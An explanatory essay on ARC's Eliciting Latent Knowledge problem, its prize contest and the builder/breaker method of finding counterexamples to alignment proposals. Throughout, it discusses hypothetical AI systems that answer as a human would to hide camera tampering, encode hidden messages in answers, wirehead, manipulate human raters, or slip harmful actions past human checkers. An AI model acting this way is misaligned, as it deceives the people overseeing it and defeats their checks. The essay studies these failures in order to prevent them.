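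A bad reporter can evade this penalty by storing a description of the predictor it is meant to work with. Before each answer, it makes a random check of the predictor against the description. It outputs nonsense if the check fails and otherwise behaves as a human simulator, so it works with only one predictor. Storing the description adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe. For example, a simulation of physics can contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Its description is short enough to store, even though the simulation is so large that direct translation takes a lot of computation.

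One complication is that the predictor also needs information about how the world starts out, including what people are like, and no short description covers that. Christiano and colleagues didn't think this would save the strategy, but didn't consider the question completely settled.

A human simulator makes each answer convincing by itself but doesn't make its answers consistent with each other, so developers could compare its answers about many situations. For example, tampering might occur in two nearly identical situations but be visible to people in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it is probably simulating people.

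Statistical patterns could also reveal it. Suppose the AI repeatedly reads one location in memory, which looks innocent but can corrupt the camera. The predictor then gives a 49% chance of tampering and a separate 1% chance that the vault actually stops the robber. People who don't know what the memory trick does would give each a 1% chance. The video shows a safe diamond in either case, so the predictor gives that picture about a 50% chance, while people would give it about 2%.

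A person who sees the diamond will think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and will hardly ever believe both. Over many forecasts, the human simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time, a successful defence about 25% of the time, and both together less than 1% of the time, whereas unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time, and both together about half a percent of the time, as expected for unrelated events. Developers could penalise the human simulator's pattern.

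Christiano and colleagues hoped that a bad reporter would need a lot of computation to pass such checks, because it wouldn't have information about which other situations the developers would compare. They cite a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A questioner can verify far more by questioning two parties that can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two have to give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked.

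The breaker responds with a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would seem suspicious, and adjusts the answers to remove them. This requires identifying where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to do that would take a lot of compute, but a much smaller model might be good enough. If the predictor's net is a trillion times the size of the human net, even repeatedly running a model twice the size of the human net takes almost no compute by comparison.

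The report describes this counterexample as "very far from watertight". Some consistency check might still make honesty the policy that takes the least computation, so Christiano and colleagues saw consistency checks as a natural complement to the penalty on computation time.

### What contest entries had to survive

ARC ran its public contest in January and February 2022. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, if several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could post the idea and a counterexample in the comments. Later entries then had to address that counterexample as well as all those already published.

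Some of the existing counterexamples came from the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, in which Christiano replied to ideas that people had suggested after reading the report. One idea was to install extra sensors, keep their readings out of the predictor's training, and show them to the people who label the clips. But a reporter could deduce that the sensors existed, predict their readings, and simulate a person who had seen everything.

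Another idea was to ask a second AI to design an experiment that would expose tampering. For example, it might help people build an X-ray machine to show that the room was empty. But an experiment can also create misleading evidence, so an AI might make an untouched room look suspicious. The builder could respond by counting steps, on the theory that revealing existing tampering should take fewer steps than carrying out new tampering.

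Christiano replied with a hypothetical case in which 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, ten steps are enough to reveal it, so the test works. After 2,100 steps, revealing it takes 200, while tampering from scratch might take little more than 100, so the AI that tampered most would look the most innocent.

A third group of ideas assumed that covert tampering resembles obvious tampering. An AI that can make the camera show a diamond could presumably make it show something absurd with almost the same actions, and people would recognise the absurd picture as fake. Christiano imagined an AI that first installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any small change to the plan would then lead to no tampering, so people would have no similar case of obvious tampering to compare the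 plan with.

The contest announcement turned these failures into a list of conditions. An entry had to work in a world where all of them held at once, or explain why some were impossible or inconsistent with each other. The list below groups the conditions by the strategy they defeat.

| Condition in the test case | Strategy it defeats |
|---|---|
| The predictor's net reflects facts that people can't learn within the budget, even with AI help | Operator labels and AI-assisted science |
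| The human net is far simpler than the predictor's, and translating between them can be very complicated | Penalty on complexity |
| Direct translation takes enormous computation, while the inference needed to simulate people is easy | Penalty on computation time (partly open) |
| A model can sometimes predict what people will believe before it knows what is true | Penalty on late-computed variables |
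| The predictor's net is huge but has a very short description | Penalty on working with many predictors |
| After tampering, no further action reveals that anything is wrong | Experiments to expose tampering |
| Covert tampering has no similarity to obvious tampering that people could recognise | Comparison with obvious tampering |

ARC advised entrants that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough. It thought this would most plausibly prove wrong if someone found a reliable way to make cheating computationally hard, perhaps through consistency checks or AI help for human checkers.

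### Results of the contest

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covered entries submitted before 14 January. ARC had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. ARC's *ELK prize results* reported 197 proposals by the end of the contest. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

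A strategy could win a prize without working, as long as defeating it took a new counterexample. ARC published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries. Nobody received the maximum prize of $50,000, which ARC had reserved for an idea that was new to it and was either especially promising or needed a new idea to break. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and some contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

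Sam Marks, who received the largest award of the first round, $20,000, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that small changes in the world should produce only small changes in its answers. Suppose a robber makes repeated attempts to cover the camera with a screen that shows a film of the room, putting it up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames, so viewers can't see it happen. The world has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, and neither have the direct translator's answers. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and that it is safe on the tenth, a jump that developers could penalise.

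This requires a way to tell when the world has changed only a little. The obvious way is to look for pairs of situations in which the predictor's internal states are close together. But a predictor might represent the world as a set of sentences, and adding the word "not" to one of them would barely change its state while greatly changing the world it describes. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly, and a human simulator's might change more smoothly.

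The builder could try to train a predictor whose internal states change continuously with the world. Nobody knows whether such a representation always exists, and the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a slightly different push on a ball can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had not found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

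Most of the winning entries rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might, for example, have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. A human simulator's answers should be less helpful, since they leave out what the predictor knows but people can't see. A simple counterexample is a reporter that hides a message in its choice of words. To prevent this, entrants proposed stripping out the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent.

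That left questions whose answers people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A reporter could make up those answers and use them as a code. ARC could block the moon question by allowing only relevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the evidence also leaves many relevant facts unsettled. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, so entries that failed only against this version of the counterexample could win prizes.

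Abram Demski proposed altering the predictor's internal state until the reporter changed one answer, then checking whether the reporter's other answers changed sensibly. The breaker's counterexample is a bad reporter that monitors one spot in the predictor. If someone has altered that spot, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of an imaginary situation and answers as a person who believed in that situation would. Altering the spot is easier than making a realistic change elsewhere, so the test makes that alteration and the bad reporter's answers look sensible.

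Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough that the simplest reporter would be honest, and each later reporter would need only a small update. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. They expect a system that starts out honest to stay honest because becoming dishonest would require a bigger change.

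The weakness is that a predictor may acquire a new way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, it might first reason about moving objects and later also start calculating individual cells. The new method might have little influence on its forecasts at first, but an honest reporter would already need a new translation for it. Adding a human simulator just for that part could be simpler. The reporter would then be honest about some of what the predictor knows and answer as a human would about the rest.

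### A named hard case but no solution

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving ELK, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture of it.

Neither the report nor the contest produced a solution. The search did produce a precise hard case, ontology identification, and a list of ways in which strategies kept failing. The builder also learned something from each counterexample about how to make a bad reporter's job harder. For practical use, the report suggests that developers train many reporters, with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reports tampering. This requires only one reporter to be honest about a given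 problem. Taking the majority answer would be worse, since most of the reporters might be human simulators.

The search made less progress in explaining why ELK is hard. Christiano and colleagues first thought the core of the problem was finding any training score that prefers the direct translator. After several penalties achieved this in the simplest cases, they were no longer sure that ELK had a fundamental difficulty. If it did, they thought nobody had yet found a counterexample that cleanly captured it. They were most excited about examining the *reasons* why a reporter's answers are consistent, but they couldn't yet say exactly what a reason was. The Alignment Research Center later turned to a more formal programme, built around an open problem about when to presume that things are independent.

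The vault example assumes that a predictor that correctly forecasts a faked picture must have worked out that someone faked it. The Alignment Research Center's later *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers predictors for which this isn't true. Such a predictor would forecast smiling people on camera without in any sense knowing whether the people were really there or something had tampered with the sensors, so even a perfect direct translator would have no such knowledge to translate. ARC called the situation "extremely weird" and noted that one could reasonably decide it wasn't an ELK failure at all, but someone planning with that predictor would still be unable to tell a good future from a faked one.

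## What counts as a counterexample

ARC was unsure whether its last case was an ELK failure at all, and that depends on what a breaker has to show. In mathematics, a counterexample has an exact definition. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, divide a claim into a set of conditions, H, and a proposition, P. The claim is true if every x that satisfies H also satisfies P, which they write as H(x) ⟹ P(x). A counterexample is an x that satisfies H but not P.

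Nine is a counterexample to the claim that every odd number greater than 1 is prime, because it is odd and equals 3 × 3. Eight isn't prime, but the claim doesn't cover it because it isn't odd. Seven is odd, but it isn't a counterexample because it is prime. A proposed counterexample can therefore fail either because it doesn't meet the claim's conditions or because it has the property the claim asserts.

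For computer programs, a machine can check both that an input is allowed and that the program fails on it. Sinha and colleagues test whether AI models can find inputs that break faulty solutions to programming problems. A script checks that the input obeys the limits in the problem statement. A program known to be correct then runs on the same input, and if its output differs from the faulty solution's, the input is a counterexample. Nobody has such a script or a known correct answer for checking a story about a future AI.

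### Replacing H and P

A counterexample to the claim that an alignment proposal works is a hypothetical world together with the system that developers end up with when they follow the proposal there. The world has to be possible, the training has to be able to produce that system in it, and the system has to be bad in the way the proposal was meant to prevent.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano rejects an algorithm if he can tell a story in which it is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. He chose egregious misalignment because it is so far from what anyone wants. Few failures are distinct enough for anyone to hope to avoid them in the worst case. In the comments, he compared egregious misalignment to a malicious file that makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes when unzipped. Programmers should be able to rule that out, whatever the facts about compression. He agreed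 with a critic that egregious misalignment might be the default if developers took no precautions.

For ELK, P has several parts. Christiano and colleagues start with a model and a way of training it, and ask the builder for modified versions of both. The modified training should use a similar amount of computation. The resulting model should run about as fast as the original and do its original job about as well. When asked a question, it should not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. A breaker can attack any of these parts. One counterexample was about the computation requirement, because teaching people what a predictor has learned could take far more resources than training it. Most of the others were about the answers.

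| Claim | x | Conditions H | Proposition P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every odd number above 1 is prime | a whole number | x is odd and greater than 1 | x is prime |
| This program solves the problem | an input | x obeys the limits in the problem statement | the program gives the correct output |
| This strategy solves ELK | a world and the model that training produces there | the world is possible and the training could produce the model | the model is competitive and gives no answer it knows is worse than another |

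A story about the world can never be as exact as a number or an input. Christiano compares the breaker to a theorist who worries that an algorithm will be slow on a network made of two dense clusters with two links between them. That description is vague, but the theorist could make it exact by listing every point and link. Christiano accepts that theorists therefore have better-grounded intuitions about what counts as a hard case. He thinks the difference is mostly a matter of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole network and breakers can often be exact about the part of a story that matters. For example, if the story involves a model that makes logical deductions, the breaker can specify the model's formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs.

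### Three conditions for ELK

Christiano and colleagues require a breaker to argue that the model gave a bad answer "despite knowing better". This involves three conditions:

1. The model understands the question.
2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong.
3. It knows that its answer is wrong.

Suppose the AI in the vault replaces the diamond with a convincing fake and moves the real one out of the building. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. Someone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault, and the reporter answers yes. This case meets all three conditions.

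A model understands a question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. For example, a model that can predict what people would say about a diamond hidden behind a false wall has a good grasp of "still in the room". A model that has seen only silent footage of vaults with no people in them might track the diamond perfectly but have no information about what people mean by "the room", so a wrong answer could be a misunderstanding. Christiano's essay excludes cases like this because it doesn't require a solution to work for models that can't use language or don't roughly understand what people want. The breaker therefore can't base a counterexample on the model being too weak.

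For an answer to be unambiguously wrong, the question usually has to be about something concrete, and the situation has to be a central example of what it asks about. Christiano and colleagues contrast two thieves. One quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away, and the other replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years. The breaker should use the quick swap, because the diamond is then plainly gone, whereas people could reasonably disagree about whether the slow replacement leaves the same diamond.

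The model is most likely to know that its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while reporting that the event didn't happen. In the vault example, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because it has worked out that there will be a fake. If the thief's trick also fools the predictor, the reporter's answer is still wrong, but there is no knowledge to elicit. An in-between case is a predictor that has learned that a picture of a diamond always follows a certain sequence of commands, but not that the commands freeze the camera. Its forecast is right, but it is doubtful whether it knows anything about the camera.

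The human simulator from the first round gives wrong answers even when the question is very simple and the predictor understands the world very well. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on clear-cut failures like this. They would consider a strategy very promising if its only remaining failures left people unsure whether the model had made a mistake.

### Why the questions are narrow

Christiano and colleagues call this version of the problem "narrow" ELK. It covers only questions that already mean something to people and that have a clear answer for anyone who understands what is happening. The reporter doesn't have to teach people new concepts or describe important events they have no way to ask about.

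The breaker must also show that the model hid something that matters. Suppose a forecast shows people living normal lives. People would assume the ordinary explanation, that the AI kept them safe and working cameras recorded the result. But the camera might be pointed at a film, the people might be actors or lifelike machines, or tiny computers might be controlling their neurons. Each alternative looks normal only because someone has worked to make it look that way. The reporter needn't explain how, and can even attribute the result to chance, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation.

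Some borderline cases become clear when the question is why things look the way they do. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes, even though its model contains no permanent objects. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with an identical one, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation would also be wrong if someone had replaced the chair piece by piece, although people might then disagree about whether it was still the same chair. A breaker could likewise ask whether anyone has tampered with the slowly replaced diamond.

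The ordinary explanation also determines what the reporter may leave out. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. People would have attributed his choice to chance, so the reporter can acceptably answer "chance" without mentioning the machines. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, people will assume that Bob says "Paris" because he remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and worked out the answer, saying that he learned it at school is unambiguously wrong.

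A case can fail as a counterexample because the human concept in it is too poor to support unambiguous statements. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues would never accept a case about miasma, or bad air, as a compelling counterexample. They still have an intuition about what an AI that knows about viruses should tell people who think that miasma causes flu. If ten people catch flu at a party, the AI should report miasma, because something real is causing the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner has made all the guests ill, it shouldn't.

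The narrow restriction excludes some serious harms. A brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world might design a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making them. The viewer, if shown a forecast of their next day, would see nothing wrong with having watched the advertisement. Narrow ELK doesn't require the reporter to flag it, so this case isn't a counterexample to a strategy for narrow ELK.

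Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough anyway. An AI that keeps people safe can leave the hardest questions to their wiser future selves, and if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. They hope to catch the marketer by comparing the many advertisements the viewer might have seen. In almost all of those futures the viewer doesn't come to value paperclips, so a future in which the viewer does stands out. They acknowledge that making this precise is very complicated, so it is still uncertain whether solving the narrow problem is enough for safety. Their more modest reason for starting with the narrow problem is that nobody can yet solve even that.

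### When does a model "know" something?

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. An appendix to their report instead lists features that together strongly suggest that a model knew better. Suppose again that the reporter says the diamond is in the room when it isn't. The features are:

- The question is clearly about a fact in the world, here the diamond's location, in this case and in all the relevant training examples.
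- The answer that the reporter gave is very different from the better one.
- The fact has visible effects that people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people talk about the fact, and would answer correctly when people could work it out themselves, if this improved its training score.
- The fact matters to the model's original task, so the best forecast depends on where the diamond is.
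- Something in the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking is part of the reason that the model forecasts well.
- In this particular case, the same tracking makes the forecast more accurate than it would have been if the reporter's answer were true.

The last feature is the hardest to check. Suppose the fake reflects slightly less light than the diamond, and the predictor forecasts this difference, which no viewer would notice. If the diamond had stayed in the room, the forecast would have been slightly wrong, so the predictor must have used the theft to get the picture right. If the fake is flawless, the forecast would be just as accurate with the real diamond in the room, so it is harder to say whether the case has this feature.

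Christiano and colleagues don't consider any of these features necessary for knowledge. The builder can also accept that a case has all of them and still argue that the model didn't really know. They leave such disputes to human judgement and don't expect a formal definition until someone solves the problem. They find this unsatisfying but harmless so far, because every strategy they considered fails in cases where the model's knowledge isn't in doubt. Other researchers dispute whether the field can get far with undefined terms like "knowledge".

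The difficulty remained after the original report. One of ARC's researchers later discussed the related hope of detecting when a model does well on an input "for the wrong reasons", and wrote that nobody had managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

### When is a story plausible?

To meet H, a breaker's story has to be possible, but researchers can't describe a whole world in full to check that it is. Christiano counts a story as plausible if there is some plausible way to fill in all its details. He looks for contradictions by adding a few details at a time, as he did with the story of the faked video.

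Rohin Shah, who then worked at the AI company DeepMind and wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, asked Christiano how compelling a failure story must be before he goes back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that he has "a pretty low bar" and treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise. The burden of proof therefore falls mostly on the builder.

Another commenter pointed out that the method depends on how plausible a counterexample must be. If anything logically and physically possible counts, the builder needs almost total security. Under a strict standard, the method comes close to considering only what will probably happen. Christiano thought plausibility was a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line. In his view, the most plausible remaining failure could become less and less plausible over time, until it was obviously not going to happen.

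His essay includes a story that failed this test and then recovered. It concerns imitative generalisation, the method that searches for a change to people's model of the world that would let them make better forecasts. The method favours changes that people find probable. The story goes as follows:

1. An AI learns to model the world as atoms, and predicts everything else, including what people do, by simulating them.
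2. It finds an easy way to read its training data off the simulation, perhaps by looking up the bits stored in a simulated computer. It therefore never has to learn explicitly how atoms make up familiar things.
3. People who want to forecast the same data need all the facts about atoms. Adding facts about how atoms relate to familiar things makes the change to their model less probable and doesn't improve their forecasts.
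4. The search therefore leaves those extra facts out. People can now forecast the video but can't tell what is happening in the world.

Christiano found a contradiction that briefly saved the proposal. The computer that runs the simulation is part of the world that the AI has to predict, and a computer can't simulate in atomic detail a world that includes itself.

But the AI doesn't have to simulate every atom. It could reason roughly about some parts of the world and still use concepts that are more detailed than human ones, or simpler but alien. The facts connecting these concepts to familiar things would still make the change less probable without improving the forecasts. Christiano concluded that the repaired story could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the method. So the builder can't always rule out a counterexample by finding an inconsistency in it, because the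 breaker may be able to remove the inconsistent detail and keep the failure.

Christiano thinks that if a story violates an assumption about reality that researchers want to rely on, they should state the assumption and explain why it excuses the failure. They can then discard every other story that violates it.

Some stories are very difficult to contradict. In the round about AI-assisted science, for example, a builder could keep proposing practical ways for people to learn what the predictor knows, and the breaker could answer each time that the method wouldn't work. Christiano and colleagues didn't see how the builder could expose a contradiction in those answers. This is a weakness of treating stories as plausible by default, since a breaker can win by insisting that something is impossible without showing why.

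### Bad assumptions and gaps in the argument

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski has the builder make an explicit argument for safety. The argument should rest on as few assumptions as possible, each as plausible as possible, and every step should be sound. The breaker's job is to expose implausible assumptions and gaps in the reasoning.

Wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal, can illustrate both jobs. Suppose the builder assumes that an AI trained by reward will come to care about its task. The breaker describes an AI that understands how people produce the reward and cares about maximizing it. This AI also fits everything that happened in training, so the assumption looks doubtful. If a plan *relied* on the AI wireheading, Demski would instead have the breaker ask what happens if it doesn't.

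A counterexample can reveal a gap between a true assumption and the conclusion drawn from it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI gets feedback only on its current situation, so it can never experience anything that contradicts the hypothesis that its goal is to maximise whatever number its reward circuit produces. It might therefore fail to learn that wireheading is wrong. Everitt and colleagues proposed that people should also rate hypothetical situations, so that they could give a low rating to one in which the AI tampers with its reward. A builder might assume that people can do this and conclude that the AI will learn not to manipulate its feedback. Demski's breaker can grant the assumption and reply that the AI might manipulate the people who rate it from another situation.

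In the formal sense, only the gap is a counterexample. The builder claims that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, and the manipulated raters are a case where the assumptions hold but the system isn't safe. An AI that violates the builder's assumption is more like the number eight, because the claim doesn't cover it. The claim may still be true, but it may not apply to the world developers face. How much this matters depends partly on how likely such an AI is.

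A builder can fill a gap by adding an assumption, but the breaker can then attack that assumption as implausible. Demski considers a fiddly technical objection a good sign, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have produced a counterexample showing why.

### "You can't control what it learns"

Shah raised a more general difficulty in a comment under Christiano's essay. He liked the method but worried that a breaker could defeat every proposal with the same objection, that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a system learns or how these will work in new circumstances.

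Christiano replied that this wasn't what he was looking for. A failure story has to end with something bad happening. The breaker could start with the trivial story that the algorithm fails and everyone dies, but then has to find out whether that story is plausible by explaining how the model is thinking and why this leads it to kill people.

Shah then offered a template in which developers train a model with some algorithm and fail to consider one circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider, but it does something terrible when it meets the one they missed. He thought this met Christiano's standard because it was consistent with everything anyone knew. But he admitted that he usually couldn't name the missed circumstance, since developers with good AI assistants could presumably think of anything he could.

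Christiano said this was roughly where he starts. He would then ask what about that rule and that circumstance makes the AI kill people. He usually begins by describing a model that behaves well in training and might kill people elsewhere. He then tries to defeat his own story by finding another model that does even better in training or is easier for training to find.

The human simulator passes this test because it specifies a rule (answer as a viewer would), a missed circumstance (tampering that viewers can't detect), and a reason the result is bad (the AI searches for videos that look perfect). A builder can respond to each of these details, but Shah's template gives the builder nothing to change.

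However, Shah worried about circumstances that nobody thinks of, and nobody can tell a detailed story about those. A proposal could therefore survive every story that meets Christiano's standard and still fail in the way Shah described. Christiano allowed for something like this in his essay, since he expected experiments to reveal failures that the theoretical work had missed.

Christiano also agreed that his standard involves discretion. He can't specify a model's billion parameters, so he asks for more detail about a story a limited number of times, then accepts it if it seems plausible enough. Shah didn't think they disagreed about the method, but he said he couldn't yet use it himself because he couldn't reproduce Christiano's intuitions about which stories to accept.

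## What a broken or unbroken proposal shows

If the players agree on a counterexample, the proposal fails in at least one plausible world, and under the worst-case standard the builder has to change it. But developers usually want to know how dangerous the proposal would be if they used it. The counterexample may be strong or weak evidence about that, depending on why the researchers assumed the worst.

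*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst case. He wrote the essay after noticing that he had been confusing two of them.

### Adversaries and training processes

The reasons he had confused have to do with adversaries and training. As an example of an adversary, Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks. The AI will probably find something harmful that all ten miss. Only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, but that doesn't make the checking safe, because the AI is searching for those actions.

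Training may also produce a bad system, but it doesn't search for one. Hubinger and colleagues once argued that training can arrive at a deceptive system in more ways than at a robustly aligned one. Their argument concerns how common bad systems are among those that training could find. Shlegeris points out that if half of those systems were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving.

Suppose that 1,000 plans pass a safety check and ten of them are secretly disastrous. A plan picked at random is disastrous 1% of the time, but an adversary picks a disastrous one every time. If a breaker finds nine of the ten and the developers change the check to reject them, the risk from a random pick falls to one in 991. The adversary still uses the tenth plan, so the improved check gives almost no extra protection against an adversary.

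Both situations occur in the vault. Whether training produces a human simulator depends on how training chooses between reporters, so it matters how often it would choose one. Once the developers have a human simulator, the AI's search for the best-looking video is effectively adversarial, even though nobody designed it to deceive anyone.

Mislabelled clips can push training towards the human simulator, so comparing training to a lottery is fair only when the good and bad reporters score about equally.

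When a builder calls a failure far-fetched, the right reply depends on whether the failure comes from an adversary or from training. With an adversary, the breaker can agree that the action is strange but answer that a powerful process is selecting for actions like it. The builder then has to show that there is no such process, or that the harmful actions don't exist or are too hard to find. With training, the players should argue about how often the failure would occur.

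### Assuming the worst on purpose

A researcher may also assume the worst without expecting it. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message. They didn't think someone was always listening, but a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening, and the reverse isn't true.

Christiano's worst-case standard mainly reflects his goal of finding a method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out. A counterexample shows that he hasn't found one yet. He can accept the counterexample and still think that the broken proposal would probably work.

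Another reason to study unlikely worlds is that effort may make more difference there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as alignment research progresses. On such a curve, a small amount of progress reduces the risk about 25 times as much when the risk is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. People who think the overall risk is low should therefore concentrate on worlds that are worse than they expect, and people who think it is above 50% should concentrate on worlds that are better than they expect.

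Mary Phuong, another safety researcher, suggested sorting these arguments by whether they address when people should *believe* that things will go badly or when people should focus on worlds where they do. A breaker who has answered only the second question hasn't told developers how likely a bad outcome is.

One commenter on the essay objected that worst-case assumptions usually make machine learning problems impossible. For example, no method can predict well in every conceivable world, because the future might have nothing in common with the past. Another commenter replied that this depends on the goal. Some methods are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best of a fixed set of strategies, whatever happens. Building a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner might be a similarly modest goal, but nobody has shown that it is feasible in the worst case.

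If every proposal breaks, the standard may be unattainable. When Christiano has many failure stories and no new algorithms, he tries to combine the stories into one general account of why alignment might be impossible. He counts this as a second kind of success, because it could identify the assumptions about the world that any working method would need.

### Claims about probability

When the builder claims only that a plan will *probably* work, as Demski allows, the breaker still looks for counterexamples. If the builder thinks a counterexample is improbable, they have to state an assumption that makes it so, and the breaker can attack that assumption.

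Demski's example is a plan that works if at least one of several coins lands heads. The breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten fair coins, the chance of this is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which might be high enough to reject the plan. With thirty, it is below one in a billion. With billions of coins, the objection is still logically correct, but the outcome is too unlikely to worry about.

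An improbable counterexample can matter more than its probability suggests, because it may be one of many. Demski wants players to consider whether the breaker could obviously produce others like it. Similarly, Shlegeris describes a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and corrupts it. He doesn't think this scenario is very likely to cause a catastrophe, but he thinks there are probably 100 equally plausible ones. If each independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

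Demski thinks AI safety needs unusually rigorous plans because a failure could be so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt. He asks builders for arguments with few, plausible assumptions and sound steps. He calls a plan robust if it has such an argument, and if the argument also states its assumptions clearly and ends in a meaningful guarantee of safety.

He admires the quantilizer, a proposed AI that doesn't look for the best possible action. One version ranks the actions that a person might take and picks at random from the top 1%. Suppose that one in a million of the person's actions would be catastrophic. Even if all of those ranked in the top 1%, the AI's chance of picking one would be at most one in 10,000. This guarantee requires settling very little about what counts as a catastrophe. A breaker could still ask where the figure of one in a million came from, or point out that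 the bound allows about one catastrophe in every 10,000 actions.

Fewer assumptions are better because the doubts about each one add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. They took a small fragment, with seven components, of an argument that an AI couldn't help with serious cyberattacks. With 95% confidence in each component, they would have had only 0.95⁷, or about 70%, confidence in the conclusion. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expected to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future.

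That calculation applies to an argument that needs all its components to be true, and Barrett and colleagues noted that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. Demski's "safety margin" measures this as the number of assumptions that can fail while at least one argument for safety still stands. Suppose a plan has three assumptions and three arguments, each of which uses a different pair of them. If any one assumption fails, the argument that doesn't use it survives, so the safety margin is one.

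If each assumption has an independent 90% chance of being true, an argument that needs all three has a 73% chance of holding. The plan with three arguments needs only two of the three assumptions to be true, which has a 97% chance. Demski warns that people could inflate the safety margin by counting weak arguments. By his standards, the field doesn't yet have even one confident argument that a safety measure is adequate, so its safety margin would be zero.

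### Do breakers discard good methods too early?

Nobody knows the odds of most alignment failures as exactly as the odds of flipping ten tails in a row. But experiments could sometimes improve the estimates, which is the basis of Turner's complaint that breakers drive researchers away from simple methods.

In Turner's diamond example, developers start with a model that has learned by predicting data and imitating people, then reward it for approaching diamonds. Turner conjectures that the initial model won't represent its own training in any detail, although it might know about training in general. If the first rewards strengthen its existing concept of a diamond, later rewards will keep strengthening that concept, and a motive based on the training process may never develop. He suggests testing this by finding the concepts that influence the model's decisions at the start and tracking how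 reward training changes their influence.

He agrees that on the day before launch, developers should count every doubt against the plan, but researchers who are still comparing approaches can reduce their uncertainty. If they treat it as fixed, they may abandon a simple method and spend years on complicated alternatives to avoid a danger that doesn't exist.

Demski compares the game to searching a tree of possibilities. A counterexample lowers the players' estimate of one branch, and they should go back to that branch if the others turn out worse. A builder can also respond to a counterexample by running an experiment. Turner accepted that bad play isn't a fault in the game itself, and said he was criticising the practice as he remembered it, not the ideal version.

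They still disagree about how much researchers can learn from today's experiments. Demski is reluctant to extend results from current systems to highly capable ones. He compares doing so to judging the land beyond a hill by inspecting the near side. He finds Turner's conjecture reasonable for smaller networks, but a large enough network might contain, by chance, from the start, one part that models the training process and another that pursues the intended goal. Training would then have to favour the second part, even though both might earn the same reward.

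Turner replied that, if this argument were right, no way of scoring a model would be safe, because a part of the model that aims for a good score can do well on all of them. He also thought the argument singled out one motive from the enormous range that the first few updates could strengthen. He allows that the AI may eventually understand its training, but claims that its early motives will form before then.

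Demski thinks people need a reliable way to favour the right motive. He would consider the problem basically solved if someone found a measure of simplicity that ruled out models of the training process, but researchers had tried and failed to find one. He expects developers will need training signals based on what happens inside a network as well as on its answers.

They also disagree about what happens if an AI ends up with both motives. Turner thinks this is acceptable because an AI can value several things. Demski worries that an AI that is uncertain which of two goals is right, and maximises expected value, might sacrifice one completely because the other is slightly more probable. An AI that treated its goals like two people striking a bargain would divide its efforts between them, but Demski sees no reason to assume that training would produce such an AI by default.

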